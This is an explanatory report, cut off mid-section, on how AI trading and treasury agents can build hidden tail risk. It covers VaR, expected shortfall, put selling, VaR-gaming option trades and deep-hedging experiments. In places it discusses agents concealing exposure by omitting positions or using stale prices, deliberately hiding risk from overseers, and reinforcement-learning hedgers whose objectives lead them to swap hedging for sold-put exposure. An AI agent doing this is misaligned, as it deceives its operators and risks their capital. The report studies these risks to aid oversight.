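# Detecting hidden tail risk in AI trading and treasury agents

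## Tail risk, common risk metrics and the financial work AI agents do

Tail risk is the risk of rare, very large losses. The name refers to the tails of a probability distribution, where extreme results lie, far from the middle where most days' results cluster. A portfolio can earn a little in nearly every month and still carry enough tail risk to bankrupt its owner in an afternoon. Fund managers, bank traders and corporate treasurers have all built such portfolios, some without knowing it.

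In 2026 several brokers opened their accounts to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions with little or no human approval of each one. The actions considered here are trades, borrowing and transfers. An agent has hidden tail exposure when a position it holds or its pattern of trading carries large tail risk that its reported metrics do not show.

### The metrics

The examples below use an account that starts with $1 million of its owner's money.

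| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Gain or loss over a period, as a share of the starting value | $1,000,000 grows to $1,010,000 in a month: 1% |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance of returns from their average | Monthly returns alternate between +3% and −1%: the average is 1%, the standard deviation 2% |
| Sharpe ratio | Average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation | Average 1%, risk-free rate 0.2%, standard deviation 2%: 0.4 on monthly figures |
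| Drawdown | Fall from an earlier peak | The account climbs to $1.2 million, then drops to $900,000: 25% |
| Leverage | Exposure larger than the capital that supports it | $5 million of shares on $1 million of capital: a 10% fall in the shares takes half the capital |
| Margin | Collateral that a broker or lender demands against possible losses | At 10%, those shares need $500,000; if the broker moves to 25%, they need $1.25 million, more than the account holds |
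| Value at risk (VaR) | The loss that a portfolio will stay within, with a stated probability, over a stated period | A one-day 99% VaR of $30,000: on 99 days in 100 the account loses $30,000 or less |
| Expected shortfall (ES) | The average loss in the worst stated share of cases | Losses on the worst 2.5% of days average $45,000: the 97.5% ES is $45,000 |

Return, standard deviation, Sharpe ratio and drawdown usually describe past performance. VaR and ES are estimates of future losses, based on a model or historical period that someone has to choose.

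The difference between VaR and ES matters a good deal here because VaR marks only where the tail of losses starts, while ES averages the losses in the tail. Suppose a portfolio has 1,000 equally likely outcomes for tomorrow. In 975 of them it gains money or loses less than $1 million, in 24 it loses exactly $1 million, and in the last one it loses $51 million. The 99% VaR is $1 million. The 97.5% ES, which is the average loss across the worst 25 outcomes, is $3 million. If the worst loss were $501 million instead, ES would rise to $21 million and VaR would stay at $1 million.

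ES is the better measure for this reason, but it still depends on the sample. If the 1,000 outcomes come from a calm period in which the disaster never happened, ES drops to $1 million too.

### Selling options

Many examples of hidden tail risk involve options. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before a certain date. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at the strike. The buyer pays the seller a premium for this right, and the seller must trade at the strike if the buyer uses it.

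A one-month put with a strike of $80, on a share that trades at $100, might sell for a premium of $0.50. The buyer is insured against a crash. The seller, who now has a short put, keeps the $0.50 if the share ends the month at $80 or higher, which it nearly always will. If the share falls to $50, the seller must pay $80 for something worth $50 and loses $29.50 after the premium, equal to 59 months of premiums at the same rate. Selling a call on a share one does not own has no maximum loss, because the share's price can rise without limit.

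The seller usually has to post margin as well, and the broker can ask for more as the price falls and the seller's losses grow.

### Trading agents and treasury agents

A trading agent buys and sells in markets to make a profit. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies on agents built around large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. It describes a loop in which the agent takes in prices, news and charts, consults a memory of earlier trades, reasons about what to do, sends orders and stores the results in memory. Some agents also revise their own strategy code.

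Older trading software follows fixed rules or turns data into a forecast, while an agent has more room for interpretation. *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (*The News International*, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for less exposure if volatility rises dramatically, which the agent must interpret before it trades. An agent that learns from its trades can also drift into a different risk profile even if nobody changes its instructions.

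Most of what researchers know about these systems comes from simulations and historical data. Of the 80 systems in the survey that were tested in a full trading loop, Xia and colleagues found explicit transaction costs in 47 and a time-consistent split between training and test data in 50. A large minority of the results are therefore weak evidence of how the systems would perform in live trading.

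A treasury agent looks after an organisation's own money. It invests spare cash, hedges currency and interest-rate risk, and manages borrowing and liquidity so that the organisation can pay what it owes when it is due. This work is mostly safer than trading, but it can still hide tail risk. For example, an agent can save interest every month by holding less cash and relying on a bank's credit line. The saving shows up immediately, while the cost appears only if the bank withdraws the line in a week when customers pay late.

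Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested part of this work in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The paper concerns the systems through which banks pay each other immediately and in full. A bank needs a balance at the central bank to send payments, and the collateral behind that balance costs money, but if the balance is too small, payments have to wait. Aldasoro and Desai asked OpenAI's o3 model, with no special training, to act as a bank's cash manager in three short written scenarios.

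In the simplest scenario, the bank had $10, two $1 payments in the queue and a possible urgent $10 payment in the next period. The model held back the small payments in all ten runs. It was still very cautious when the chance of the urgent payment was cut to 0.1%, holding them back in seven runs out of ten. The second scenario had $1 and $2 payments waiting, a 90% chance of a $2 inflow and a 50% chance of the urgent payment. The model sent the $1 payment and held the $2 payment in nine runs out of ten. Aldasoro and Desai call this not fully optimal, since it neither preserves all the liquidity nor makes full use of the expected inflow.

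In the third scenario, the most interesting for tail risk, the model had to choose how much liquidity to buy in advance, at a cost of 1.5%. A $5 payment was waiting, an urgent $10 payment had a 90% chance of following in the second period, and each of the two periods had a 99% chance of a $5 inflow. The model chose $5 in eight of ten runs. In the reasoning reproduced in the paper, it considered the case in which both inflows fail and estimated the probability of having to borrow at 0.00045.

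But one failed inflow is enough to leave the bank $5 short of the urgent payment. If the inflows are independent, the chance of a shortfall is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%, roughly forty times the model's estimate. Buying $5 still looks like the cheapest choice given the costs in the prompt, so the decision was reasonable even though the model badly underestimated the tail risk. Anyone who checked only the decision would have missed the error. In a real crisis, the inflows would not be independent, because payers in trouble tend to delay at the same time.

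In the same paper, ChatGPT's agent mode filled in a questionnaire of treasury decisions by itself. It tended to ask for a human when it met something unusual, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sends between $1 million and $5 million. These results are encouraging but limited, because the scenarios supplied probabilities that a real treasury has to estimate.

### How far deployment has gone

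Retail brokers have moved fastest. In May 2026 Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to it. The agent gets a separate account and can use only the money the customer deposits there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The service began with shares alone, with options, cryptocurrency and futures to follow, according to Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks*. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* later listed options among the assets the agents could trade.

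Robinhood (2026) announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts by late September. The company then introduced agents that trade around the clock inside its own app. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that the agents will be available to millions of customers.

*Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes "Loops", a planned feature that would let an agent repeat a rotating options strategy while its owner is offline. This is probably the strategy retail traders call the wheel, which starts by selling puts and, if the seller has to buy the shares, goes on to sell calls on them. If so, Loops would automate put selling in a mass-market product.

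Coinbase, a large US cryptocurrency exchange, launched Coinbase for Agents on 11 June 2026. It is a separate account through which assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can trade and pay within spending limits set by the user, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). PYMNTS reported in *Coinbase Lets Users Connect AI Agents to Trading Accounts* that agents could trade derivatives as well as the currencies themselves from the first day. Derivatives offer easy leverage, so an agent's exposure can exceed its spending limit. The German broker Scalable Capital has also opened its platform to AI assistants. Crowdfund Insider lists Webull, Public.com and eToro as offering related services, and notes that older brokers such as Schwab and E*TRADE are absent.

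Large institutions appear to use AI agents differently. In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England wrote that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, and not for fully autonomous trading. Professional traders told Risk.net in November that agentic trading was far off, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026). Their view needs some discounting because they were predicting the future of their own jobs, but it fits the Bank's.

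In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn that banks' claims of AI adoption call for scepticism, because banks have no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return. Aldasoro and Desai note that predefined rules already handle some small, non-urgent payments and routine liquidity decisions in bank cash management. Their own work with o3 was an experiment in which they used the model mostly as an adviser. In the version for the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures*, they ask, more modestly, whether such models can "assist" with cash management.

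In late 2026, the most visible autonomous trading is in small accounts, which have the least professional supervision. Institutions could follow quickly. The Bank of England expects that firms may rely on AI more directly in trading once it outperforms their traditional models in tests.

### What the authorities have said

In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that financial regulators' frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic. She suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed, and raised the possibility of kill switches that would stop trading across a market. In the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers described the speech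 as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough.

The remark about humans in the loop is hard to dispute because of speed alone, and tail risk gives a second reason to accept it. A human could look at every order an agent places, find each small sale of a put harmless, and approve them all without noticing the exposure they add up to. Somebody has to measure the exposure of the accumulated portfolio, whether or not anyone approves the individual trades.

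In July, the Bank of England asked whether regulators can see what AI agents do collectively and intervene to contain it, including when agents herd into the same trades. In November, the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) stated that UK financial firms are increasingly adopting AI agents, and that the risk of agents acting against their users' objectives will grow as they take on more complex tasks with little human involvement. The committee called for robust access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing.

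The US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, covered AI agents in its 2026 oversight report. According to The News International's summary, FINRA warned that agents may act beyond what their users intended, that their chains of reasoning are hard to audit, and that general-purpose agents may lack the financial knowledge for complex tasks. It also warned that machine learning tends to fail in unexpected conditions outside a model's experience, a description that largely fits tail events.

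### Two senses of "hidden"

Exposure can stay hidden because the metrics miss it, even when the agent reports every position honestly and its operator reads every report. The portfolio with the $51 million outcome, for example, has a VaR of $1 million. The remedy is better measurement, above all calculating what the positions would lose under severe conditions.

A trader or an agent can also conceal exposure. A trader may record hedges that do not exist, and an agent may leave a position out of its summary or value it at a stale price. Improving the risk formula does not help in these cases, because its inputs are false. The remedy is evidence from a source other than the trader or the agent.

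A manager who knows that the firm watches only 99% VaR can deliberately sell puts whose losses fall in the remaining 1% of outcomes, and every number in the report will still be accurate. From outside, this looks the same as a manager selling those puts with no intent to hide the risk, which is a reason to look for the exposure first and consider intent later.

Several parties can look for hidden tail risk. The operator is the person or firm that deploys the agent and decides what it may do. In a bank or a large fund, an independent risk function measures the positions and reports separately from the people whose pay depends on the profits. Auditors check that the accounts match assets and debts that exist. Lenders, including brokers who extend margin, risk their own money, though each sees only its own dealings with the borrower. Supervisors such as FINRA and the Bank of England set rules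 for firms and can demand information from them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* counts firms' risk management and the supervision of individual firms among the ways to control agentic AI.

It is uncertain how well firms oversee their AI agents. Wealth Professional cites a Deloitte survey in which only 21% of technology and business leaders thought their organisation had a mature governance model for them. A Robinhood customer with an agent account has even fewer safeguards. The customer operates the agent but may not know what a short put is, and has no risk department or auditor, only the broker and the broker's supervisor.

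## How a strategy can look safe while it builds up a ruinous loss

The running example is an invented agent whose returns in ordinary months follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with a mean of 0.4% and a standard deviation of 0.3%. Each month there is also a 0.8% chance that it loses 60% of the account instead. All returns are net of the risk-free rate. The example is simple enough to work out exactly, and real strategies can behave much like it.

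The average return is 0.992 × 0.4% − 0.008 × 60%, or about −0.08% a month, so the strategy loses money in the long run. But over a stretch without a crash, its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33. Multiplying by the square root of 12, the usual way to annualize a monthly ratio, gives 4.6.

A Sharpe ratio of 4.6 is extraordinarily high. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes a hypothetical fund whose analysts know in advance which firms in each industry will beat the others. The fund buys the better half of every industry and bets against the worse half. Between 1981 and 1999, its Sharpe ratio would have been 4.26. An agent that has merely avoided a crash so far can therefore have a higher Sharpe ratio than a fund with this foresight.

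| Metric | Estimate from a crash-free record | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 0.4% | −0.08% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Sharpe ratio, annual | 4.6 | −0.05 |
| 99% VaR, one month | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 97.5% ES, one month | 0.3% | 19% |

The true VaR is only about 0.5%, even though the risk is very large. VaR here is the smallest loss among the worst 1% of months. Crashes make up 0.8 percentage points of that 1% and bad ordinary months make up the other 0.2, so the smallest loss is an ordinary one. If the chance of a crash rose from 0.8% to 1.1%, crashes would fill the whole 1% and VaR would jump to 60%.

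Of the worst 2.5% of outcomes, 0.8 points are crashes with losses of 60%, and 1.7 points are ordinary months with losses of about 0.34%, so the ES is (0.8 × 60% + 1.7 × 0.34%) ÷ 2.5, or about 19%. The economist Jon Danielsson notes in *Financial Risk Forecasting* (2025) that 99% VaR and 97.5% ES are nearly equal for most distributions. A wide gap between them is therefore a warning sign, and here the ES is about forty times the VaR.

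The warning appears only if somebody has put the crash into the model, and a three-year record has about a 75% chance of containing no crash. Over three years without a crash, $1 million would typically grow to $1.15 million, and a crash in the following month would reduce that to about $460,000.

### Selling insurance against crashes

The most direct way to produce returns like these is to sell puts. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), the finance professor Andrew Lo invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how well this can work for a while. The fund starts with $10 million. On each monthly expiration date it sells puts on the S&P 500, an index of large US shares, with strikes about 7% below the current level and at most three months to run. It sells as many as its capital allows under the exchange's margin rules, after setting aside extra collateral. Lo applied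 this rule to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio, annual | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| What $10 million became | $272 million | $37 million |

The fund made money in every calendar year. In August and September 1998, when Russia's default shook markets, it lost 31% while the index lost 14%. But it gained 27% in October and 23% in November, and finished the year up 87%. An investor could easily have taken this as proof that the fund could survive a crisis.

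In its first trade, in December 1991, the fund sold 2,300 puts on the S&P 500 with a strike of 360, when the index was at 387. Each put covered 100 units of the index, and the fund collected about $1.06 million. If the index had fallen about 19% by the time the puts expired, the fund would have lost its entire $10 million. The index fell by more than that on a single day in October 1987. Nothing comparable happened between 1992 and 1999, which is why the fund's record looks so good.

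Lo's figures contain a small error. A reader of Econbrowser, the economist James Hamilton's blog, checked the 1992 trades and found that the profit was overstated by about $755,000. The option prices in Lo's table confirm this. The correction lowers that year's return from 46.9% to about 39% but does not change the lesson.

Lo calls selling far-out-of-the-money puts a well-known trick that most sophisticated investors manage to avoid, though some do not. Goetzmann and colleagues describe Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. According to the *Wall Street Journal* account they quote, the manager said the fund could guarantee 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and could lose money only if the shares behind its options dropped more than 30%. A short put has much the same payoff, and the fund appears to have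 relied partly on selling puts. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

A milder form of this pattern is common among funds that aren't accused of deception. Lo compared hedge fund indices with the S&P 500 from January 1996 to November 1999. Funds in emerging-market shares rose by only 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500, but fell by 1.49% for each 1% drop. An investor who checked them only in a rising market would have thought they were almost independent of US shares. The data cover less than four years, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but we would expect the same kind of asymmetry from a seller of puts.

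Selling insurance is not wrong in itself. Catastrophe reinsurers do it for a living, as Lo points out, but they study the possible losses and set their capital reserves accordingly. Capital Decimation Partners instead sized its trades by how much margin it could post.

### The payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio

Goetzmann and colleagues worked out which pattern of returns gives an unskilled manager the highest possible Sharpe ratio. Their result explains why put selling often appears among the best-looking records.

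List the possible states of the market at the end of a period. Let pᵢ be the true probability of state i, and let qᵢ be the probability implied by market prices: the cost today of $1 payable only in that state, adjusted for interest. Leverage does not change the Sharpe ratio, so one can fix the average excess return at any positive level m, then look for the portfolio with the smallest variance among those that cost nothing to set up. Its excess return in state i is

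xᵢ = m + (m ÷ S²) × (1 − qᵢ/pᵢ), where S² = Σ(qᵢ²/pᵢ) − 1

and S is the highest Sharpe ratio that anyone can reach by trading on these states.

The ratio qᵢ/pᵢ determines the best portfolio's return in each state. In a crash the ratio is well above 1, because investors pay more for crash protection than they get back on average. The portfolio sells this protection, so it loses heavily when the crash comes. In a boom the ratio is below 1, but it cannot fall below zero, so the gain can never exceed m + m/S². The distribution of returns therefore has a cut-off right tail and a fat left tail.

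Here is an invented market with three states, for a portfolio with an average excess return of 0.5%.

| State | True probability | Probability implied by prices | Ratio | Return of the best portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1% | 4% | 4.00 | −15.4% |
| Ordinary | 79% | 79% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Boom | 20% | 17% | 0.85 | 1.3% |

The standard deviation treats an unusually large gain as risk, just like a large loss. A manager who sells calls gives up the profits of a boom in exchange for a premium in every state, which makes the record smoother. The imaginary fund with perfect foresight always had positive returns, but they varied from year to year, which kept its ratio down to 4.26.

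The manager can get close to the maximum Sharpe ratio by selling only two kinds of option. Goetzmann and colleagues consider a share index with an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 15%, when the interest rate is 5%. They calculate an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.631 for the index alone and a maximum of 0.748. Selling 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below the index and 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above it, for each unit of the index held, gives 0.743.

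These gains are modest, and over a one-month horizon the possible improvement shrinks to between 1% and 2%. The true Sharpe ratio is therefore harder to inflate than the paper's reputation suggests, but the ratio measured on a short record can be far too high. In the three-state market, the best portfolio has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31 but a measured ratio of about 2.1 when the record contains no crash, so nearly all of the inflation comes from the missing crash.

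Switching to another performance measure may not help. Many investors judge managers by alpha, the return beyond what exposure to a benchmark explains. *Performance maximization* (2011) derives the strategy that maximises alpha for a given level of risk. That strategy also consists of holding the benchmark and selling options on it.

### Raising leverage after losses

An agent can build up the same exposure without trading options. Lo's second invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, buys ordinary shares with borrowed money. When one of its 500 holdings fell from $40 to $36.50 over three weeks, the fund raised its position from 7,057 shares to 33,013. Its borrowing rose from about $297,000 to $1.24 million. When the price later reached $41.25, the fund cut the position to 2,441 shares.

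These trades copy the gains and losses of a short put with a strike of $25, but they look like a sensible habit of buying on dips. An investor could receive a full list of positions every week and still miss this, especially with 500 holdings. A broker also can't rule out short-put exposure by letting agents trade shares but not options, although a cap on borrowing would limit it.

The simplest version is the old gambling system of doubling the stake after every loss. A gambler with $1,023 starts by betting $1 on a fair coin and stops at the first win. The gambler finishes $1 ahead unless the first ten bets all lose. That has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening, and it takes the entire $1,023. The average gain is zero, but almost everyone who watches a single attempt will see the gambler win.

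More respectable managers can arrive at something similar by maximising their Sharpe ratio over a fixed period, such as a calendar year. Suppose that part of the period has passed. Goetzmann and colleagues show that a manager whose average excess return so far is zero or negative should use extreme leverage for the rest of it. If the average so far is positive, at m₁ with a Sharpe ratio of S₁, the manager should choose the leverage that gives an expected excess return of

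m₂ = m₁ × (1 + 1/S₁²) ÷ (1 + 1/S²)

for the remaining time. Take a best available ratio S of 0.6 and a standard deviation so far of 15%. A manager who has averaged 14% should aim for about 8% from now on. One who has averaged only 2% should aim for about 30%, which means taking nearly four times as much risk as the successful manager.

Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang (2007) found the same tendency in a model where the manager can trade at any time without costs. The manager takes more risk after a bad start and less after a good one. They also found that focusing on the short-term ratio significantly harms investors, even those whose horizon is only slightly longer than the manager's.

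It is less clear whether human managers behave this way. Goetzmann and colleagues cite one study in which mutual funds raised their risk after a poor first half of the year, and another that disputes the finding using daily data. They call the evidence for hedge funds mixed. The mathematics shows that the incentive exists, and a manager can respond to it without thinking of the response as gambling.

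### Options just beyond the VaR threshold

A more precise manoeuvre is possible with VaR, because VaR depends on a single point of the distribution. Danielsson described it in *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001), and his 2025 slides restate it with two put options.

Suppose a bank's 99% VaR is $10 million and the bank wants to lower it to $6 million. It buys a put that covers losses beyond $6 million. It then sells puts that cost it money only when the original loss would have exceeded $10 million. Any loss between $6 million and $10 million now stops at $6 million, apart from the premiums. Larger losses still have a probability of only 1%, so the new 99% VaR is $6 million.

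What happens to the worst losses depends on how many puts the bank sells, a detail that matters more than Danielsson's short description suggests. If the bank sells one put for each one it buys, its largest losses actually shrink by $4 million before premiums. But the far put is much cheaper than the near one, so a bank that wants the trade to pay for itself has to sell several. With three, and with premiums left aside, the outcomes are these:

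| Loss before the trade | Loss after buying one put and selling three |
|---|---|
| $8 million | $6 million |
| $10 million | $6 million |
| $12 million | $12 million |
| $20 million | $36 million |
| $30 million | $66 million |

If the bank sold thirty, its reported VaR would be $6 million. Danielsson argues that the bank is entitled to make such trades when the rules control only one point of the distribution, and that controlling expected shortfall instead would prevent them. That would work in principle, but someone would still have to estimate how likely the largest losses are.

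*Life after VaR* (Boyle, Hardy and Vorst, 2005) gives an example from trading. A share has a 1% chance of ending the week below about $88.88 and a 0.3% chance of ending at $87 or lower. The trader buys a million calls with a strike of $87 and sells a million with a strike of $88. This pair pays $1 million if the share ends at $88 or higher. To cover the cost, the trader sells enough puts with a strike of $87. The trader makes $1 million with a probability above 99% and loses money only if the share ends below $87, an outcome too unlikely to affect a 99% VaR.

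A strategy can build up a ruinous loss without anyone intending it. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied an investor who does as well as possible while obeying a VaR cap. The cap limits how often the investor may suffer a large loss, but not the size of that loss. The cheapest way to comply is to insure against moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst ones uninsured, because protection against those costs the most. When a large loss occurs, it is therefore larger than it would have been without the cap.

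The model assumes an investor who can trade continuously and buy protection against any outcome, so the size of the effect in a real market is uncertain. Still, the mechanism requires only an optimiser and a limit on how often losses occur, and many trading desks have both.

Regulators compare reported VaR with actual results, but the comparison leaves banks some room to understate it. Under the traffic-light test that international bank rules introduced in the 1990s, a bank stays in the green zone if its losses exceed its 99% VaR on no more than four days in 250. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, calculated that a bank with typically fat-tailed returns can report a VaR at least 5% below the true figure and still have the intended chance of a green result. The fatter the tail, the more the bank can understate its VaR, so the test rewards the risk it should discourage.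 They agree that ES is harder to manipulate, but find that it is usually estimated less precisely.

### Prices that lag behind true value

Some assets rarely trade, such as private loans, property and the bonds of small companies. Their reported values come from old transactions, appraisals or models, and often change only after the true value has moved. *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns* (Getmansky, Lo and Makarov, 2004) explains that the reported returns on such assets are smoother than the true ones. This smoothing understates volatility and raises the Sharpe ratio. In the paper's sample of 908 hedge funds, the amount of smoothing varied considerably between fund styles.

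Suppose a fund's reported return each month is the average of the true returns for that month and the two before it, and that true returns are independent from month to month. The average reported return is the same as the true average, but the standard deviation is lower by a factor of √3. A fund with a true monthly standard deviation of 3% reports 1.7%, which raises its Sharpe ratio by 73%. If the assets lose 12% in one month, the fund reports a 4% loss that month and in each of the next two, so investors at first see only a third of the loss.

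The lag becomes more dangerous when an agent sets its borrowing according to recent volatility, as many trading systems do. With the smoothed figures, it would take 1.7 times as much leverage as its operator intended. This could happen even with honest records and a correct formula, because the error is in the prices. If a lender then suddenly demands repayment, the agent has to sell at the current market price, not the price in its accounts.

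### Long-dated assets and short-term money

In a company's treasury, the same kind of risk can build up without any trading. An equipment leasing company might have $40 million tied up in five-year leases. It could fund them with a five-year loan, but its treasury agent instead borrows for 30 days at a time, at a rate 1.5 percentage points lower, and renews the loan every month. This saves $600,000 a year, or $50,000 a month.

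But the company now depends on its lenders to renew. If they refuse, it owes $40 million within 30 days, while the leases bring in less than $1 million a month. It then has to find another lender quickly or sell the leases to a buyer who knows it is desperate. A sale at a 15% discount would cost $6 million, which is ten years of savings. If it can do neither in time, it defaults even though every customer is still paying.

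Rising interest rates are a second danger, because the income from the leases is fixed while the cost of the loan changes every month. A rise of 3 percentage points would cost $1.2 million a year, twice what the agent was saving.

None of the usual metrics would reveal this exposure. The leases have no daily market price, so there are no daily returns from which to calculate a standard deviation or VaR, and the treasury's monthly report shows a falling interest bill. The exposure becomes obvious only when someone compares the dates on which the company must repay its debts with the dates on which its own money comes in.

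Lenders also tend to pull back when markets are falling and cash is in high demand. If the treasury agent has been selling currency options to earn a little extra income, its broker may demand more margin in the same week that lenders ask for the $40 million, and the company will have to find cash for both.

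## Why an AI agent would take on hidden tail exposure

An AI agent might take on hidden tail exposure because its objective rewards doing so, because its operator chose it for a track record that came from such exposure, or because it is deliberately hiding a risk from the people it reports to. Experiments in simulated markets support the first explanation well. The second follows from simple arithmetic, though it is unclear how often operators choose agents this way. For the third, there is good evidence that AI models sometimes deceive people in tests, but none of it concerns tail risk.

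### Objectives that give too little weight to bad outcomes

A bank that has sold a call loses money if the share rises, and can offset this risk by holding some of the shares. The usual rule, delta hedging, is to hold a number of shares equal to the option's delta, which is the amount the option's price changes when the share price moves by $1. The delta changes as the share price moves, so the bank has to keep adjusting its holding.

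Deep hedging replaces this rule with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network trades in many simulated markets and gradually changes its behaviour to improve its score. The strategy it learns therefore depends heavily on how its developers define that score.

*Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the definition matters. Each agent had to hedge one call option, sold for $3.16, with 63 trading days to expiry. The share price started at the strike price of $100. The agent adjusted its shareholding once a day and could borrow up to $100. The simulated prices came from a model with changing volatility, fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. Each agent trained on 400,000 price paths and was tested on 100,000 new ones.

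The agents differed only in the level of conditional value at risk (CVaR, also called expected shortfall) they had to minimise. CVaR at 95% covers only the worst 5% of outcomes. An agent minimising CVaR at 1% can improve its score by making large gains as well as by avoiding losses, because that measure covers all but the best 1% of outcomes.

François and colleagues then subtracted the delta hedge from each agent's position. The remainder, labelled "extra trades" below, is what the agent did beyond the standard hedge.

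| CVaR level | Outcomes it averages | Rank correlation of the agent's position with the delta hedge | Average profit of the extra trades | CVaR of the extra trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Worst 99% | −0.27 | $1.37 | −$1.31 |
| 5% | Worst 95% | −0.27 | $1.37 | −$1.17 |
| 10% | Worst 90% | −0.27 | $1.37 | −$1.04 |
| 20% | Worst 80% | −0.27 | $1.37 | −$0.81 |
| 50% | Worst 50% | −0.27 | $1.37 | $0.07 |
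| 85% | Worst 15% | 0.94 | −$0.04 | $1.21 |
| 90% | Worst 10% | 0.96 | −$0.23 | $1.60 |
| 95% | Worst 5% | 0.97 | −$0.37 | $2.12 |

At levels of 50% and below, the agents had abandoned hedging. The delta hedge explained only 0.3% of the variation in their positions, compared with 77% to 82% at the higher levels. Their extra trades earned an average of $1.37, or 43% of the option's price, but the profits had a very fat left tail.

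A negative figure in the last column means that, under the chosen measure, the extra trades are safer than doing nothing. François and colleagues call this a statistical arbitrage. At the 50% level the figure is slightly above zero, so the strategy does not meet the formal definition, and a filter that removed only formal statistical arbitrages would miss it even though it behaves much like one.

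The simulated share rose by 0.06% a day on average, so holding shares was profitable. The results barely change between 1% and 50%, which suggests that all five agents bought about as many shares as the borrowing limit allowed. The $3.16 premium and $100 of borrowed money would buy roughly one share. A sold call combined with one share has the same payoff as a sold put with the same strike. If this reading is right, an agent told to hedge a call turned it into a sold put, the position behind Lo's Capital Decimation Partners. If the share fell to $70, the agent would then lose about $28, almost nine times the premium.

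At 85% and above, the agents did hedge. Their extra trades lost a little money on average, as insurance usually does, but reduced the CVaR. At the 95% level, CVaR fell about 4%, from $3.22 under delta hedging to $3.10. Depending on its objective, the agent could therefore be slightly better than delta hedging or far more dangerous. The change happens somewhere between 50% and 85%, but François and colleagues tested no levels in that range.

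### Later experiments on hedging

The finding about high CVaR levels has held up. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) repeated the check on a straddle (a call and a put with the same strike) and let the agent hedge with another option as well as the share. It found no statistical arbitrage with CVaR at 95% or with a second measure that penalises only losses.

*Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) used simulated shares that did not rise on average, so simply holding them offered no easy profit. Each trade cost 1% of its value. The figures below are average losses in the simplest of the paper's three markets, as a percentage of the share price.

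| Hedge | Average loss in the worst 50% of outcomes | Average loss in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the worst 50% | 4.22 | 7.46 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 4.57 | 5.25 |
| Delta hedge | 4.96 | 5.98 |

The first agent scored best on its own measure but did clearly worse than the delta hedge in the worst tenth of outcomes. This also happened in the other two markets, one of which had sudden price jumps. In those markets the agent had no reason to bet on a rising share, but it could still save on trading costs by hedging less, much as a treasury agent can save interest by holding less cash. An objective that counts only the worse half of outcomes can therefore produce hidden tail exposure even when no profitable bet is available.

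Most of this work uses simulated prices, but Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, trained an agent on real S&P 500 option prices from 1996 to 2017 and tested it on 2018 to 2023. Its objective was CVaR at 95%. On average, it held about 95% of the standard hedge and leaned towards positions that gain when the market falls. This reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of 40-day test periods by 3.1%. The reduction was 8.9% in volatile falling markets, but in rising markets the agent's tail losses were 7% to 10% larger than with delta hedging. All the test periods come from one stretch of history, and the stricter of the paper's two confidence intervals for the overall reduction includes zero. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a sound objective keeps an agent hedging than that the agent beats a simple rule.

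Chen and colleagues also trained agents on simulated prices with constant volatility, which contain no crashes like those in the historical data. These agents did 1.0% worse than delta hedging on the same test, which suggests that even an agent with a good objective needs some crashes in its training data.

### Limits that count losses without measuring them

An operator may use a VaR limit to keep a profit-seeking agent safe, but Basak and Shapiro found that such a limit can give a rational investor a reason to accept larger losses in the worst states.

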